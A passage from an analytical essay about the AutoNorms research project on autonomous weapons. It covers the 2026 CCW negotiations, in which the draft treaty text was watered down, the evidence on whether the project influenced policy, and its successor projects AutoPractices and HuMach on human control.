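The GGE met twice more in 2026, in March and from late August. By then the draft text contained prohibitions, but they were weak by the project's standards. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, some participants objected early in the year that legal reviews, testing and training appeared only as recommendations. On machine learning, the draft referred to ensuring that a weapon's mission parameters could not be "significantly" modified without human intervention, which falls far short of keeping machine learning out of targeting. Another paragraph let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. The chair had taken this exception from the treaty on cluster munitions, but it looks more serious if Bode is right that training is one of the places where norms form.

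In September the group adopted a report that Løvold calls heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The decision then passed to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes this as a dispute over observers' rights.

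Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Løvold describes how the text became weaker after that. By Thursday evening delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets to show that they had not agreed on them. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without specifying whether it would be binding.

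Løvold plainly wants a treaty. He blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text during the week, but the objections he reports from the final hours are Russian. News reports agree on the result. The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reported no firm commitment to rules, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the 128 countries would continue talking until 2028.

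This bears out the 2023 comparative article, which called agreement within the CCW unlikely and recommended a process elsewhere. The forecast was fairly safe, since insiders already described the GGE's pace as "glacial or even tectonic", as Bode and Huelss (2024) noted in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*. But the failure matters for the project's argument because, for at least two more years, it leaves the people who design and use the weapons to decide how much human control is required.

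### Presence and influence

Bode clearly had access to the debate. A fellowship, a seat among a commission's experts and an invitation to a closed meeting all show that officials thought her worth hearing. A submission to a UN inquiry is weaker evidence of this, since the inquiry invited submissions. There is much less evidence that she or her colleagues changed the debate. Neither CORDIS's report nor Ruigrok's article names an official text that cites the project or adopts its wording, although both had good reason to mention one.

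Some of the official language resembles the project's, but that is poor evidence of influence. The GGE's guiding principles referred to "human-machine interaction" in 2019, a year before AutoNorms began. The summit in The Hague called for "human oversight" in 2023, but many others were using that phrase. In 2016 the campaign group Article 36 had published a briefing on meaningful human control by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, which Bode cites. The GGE's later attention to the human element could owe something to the work of Bode, SIPRI, the ICRC or the campaigners. Interviews with the diplomats who drafted the texts might show whose work influenced them.

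The project's most distinctive idea is that existing air defences have already set a low standard. This idea would be the easiest to recognize in an official text, but governments also have the most reason to keep it out, because it would turn a discussion of future weapons into a review of weapons they already have. It also poses a risk for supporters of a treaty, because a government that likes the present standard could quote the research as proof that states already accept it.

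Close work with campaigners affects some parts of the research more than others. Drone Wars UK's name is on the cover of *Meaning-less Human Control*, but the catalogue behind the report describes the automated features of 28 air defence systems from open sources, such as manufacturers' brochures. Bode and Watts published the catalogue separately, so sceptics can check the entries. The report's account of accidents needs more care because it concentrates on well-known failures, including three airliners that air defences shot down, and a campaign would choose the same cases. They show how control can break down, but not how often it does.

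The finding about the GGE is the most open to challenge because it depends on interpretation. Bode took part in the talks, favoured a treaty, and decided whether a delegation's silence counted as affirming a norm. The result would be much stronger if a second researcher classified the same statements without knowing her conclusion.

The researchers did not always agree with campaigners, however. Much of the case for a treaty had presented autonomous weapons as a future danger that states could still prevent, and Bode argued that this framing was part of the problem. She also had government partners. The Dutch government started the commission she served on and the British government paid for her note, so concerns about the influence of Drone Wars UK apply to them as well. On balance the contacts probably helped, because they gave the team access to a secretive subject, and the doubts they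 raise mainly affect claims that were already open to dispute.

### Changing practice from the bottom up

AutoPractices, the first successor, began before AutoNorms had finished. The Center for War Studies' *AutoPractices* (2024) gives its dates as 1 June 2024 to 31 December 2025. The ERC funded the project with a Proof of Concept grant, which helps researchers put earlier findings to use. Bode's team worked with Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI, Shimona Mohan of UNIDIR and Ariel Conn, another expert member of the Global Commission.

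The idea follows from the theory. If habits of design, training and use produced a poor norm without anyone intending it, people could produce a better one by deliberately adopting better habits. CORDIS's *Enhancing human agency in weapon systems integrating AI technologies* sets out three steps: the team would map how different groups' practices affect human control, draw up best practices with those groups at three workshops, and share the results in a toolkit. The toolkit covers a system's whole life because, as Bode told Ruigrok, there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use. Designers decide early on whether an operator will be able to see why the software picked a target, or question the choice.

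This is a sensible response to stalled negotiations, since a defence ministry can change its training without Russia's consent. But the toolkit is voluntary, and it doesn't remove the pressures that produced the old habits. A ship's crew facing a fast missile will still have only seconds to react. The method has better prospects with decision support systems, where planners often have more time and commanders can choose to slow down. Its success will depend on whether armies change how they buy systems and train people. Such changes would be much better evidence of the project's influence than further invitations to speak.

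The second successor is HuMach, a longer academic project funded by the Independent Research Fund Denmark. According to its page, the Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024), it runs from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2028. Its subject is "distributed agency", the idea that people and machines share in making decisions. The researchers plan to examine how much room this leaves for human deliberation by studying the "responsible AI" policies of some Western states. Their partners include Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI and, in a personal capacity, Anisa Heritage of the British army's academy at Sandhurst.

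HuMach revises AutoNorms' account of the human role. AutoNorms mostly described a role that shrank as machines took over tasks, which implies that a rule could return those tasks to people. In Bode's newer account, an analyst who works with an AI system all day comes to see the battlefield partly in terms of the system's categories, and would do so even when making a decision without it. The law of armed conflict still holds people responsible, and they cannot transfer their obligations to a machine. Anyone drafting a treaty on human control would therefore have to specify whose judgement counts, and at which stage, in a process that no single person directs.
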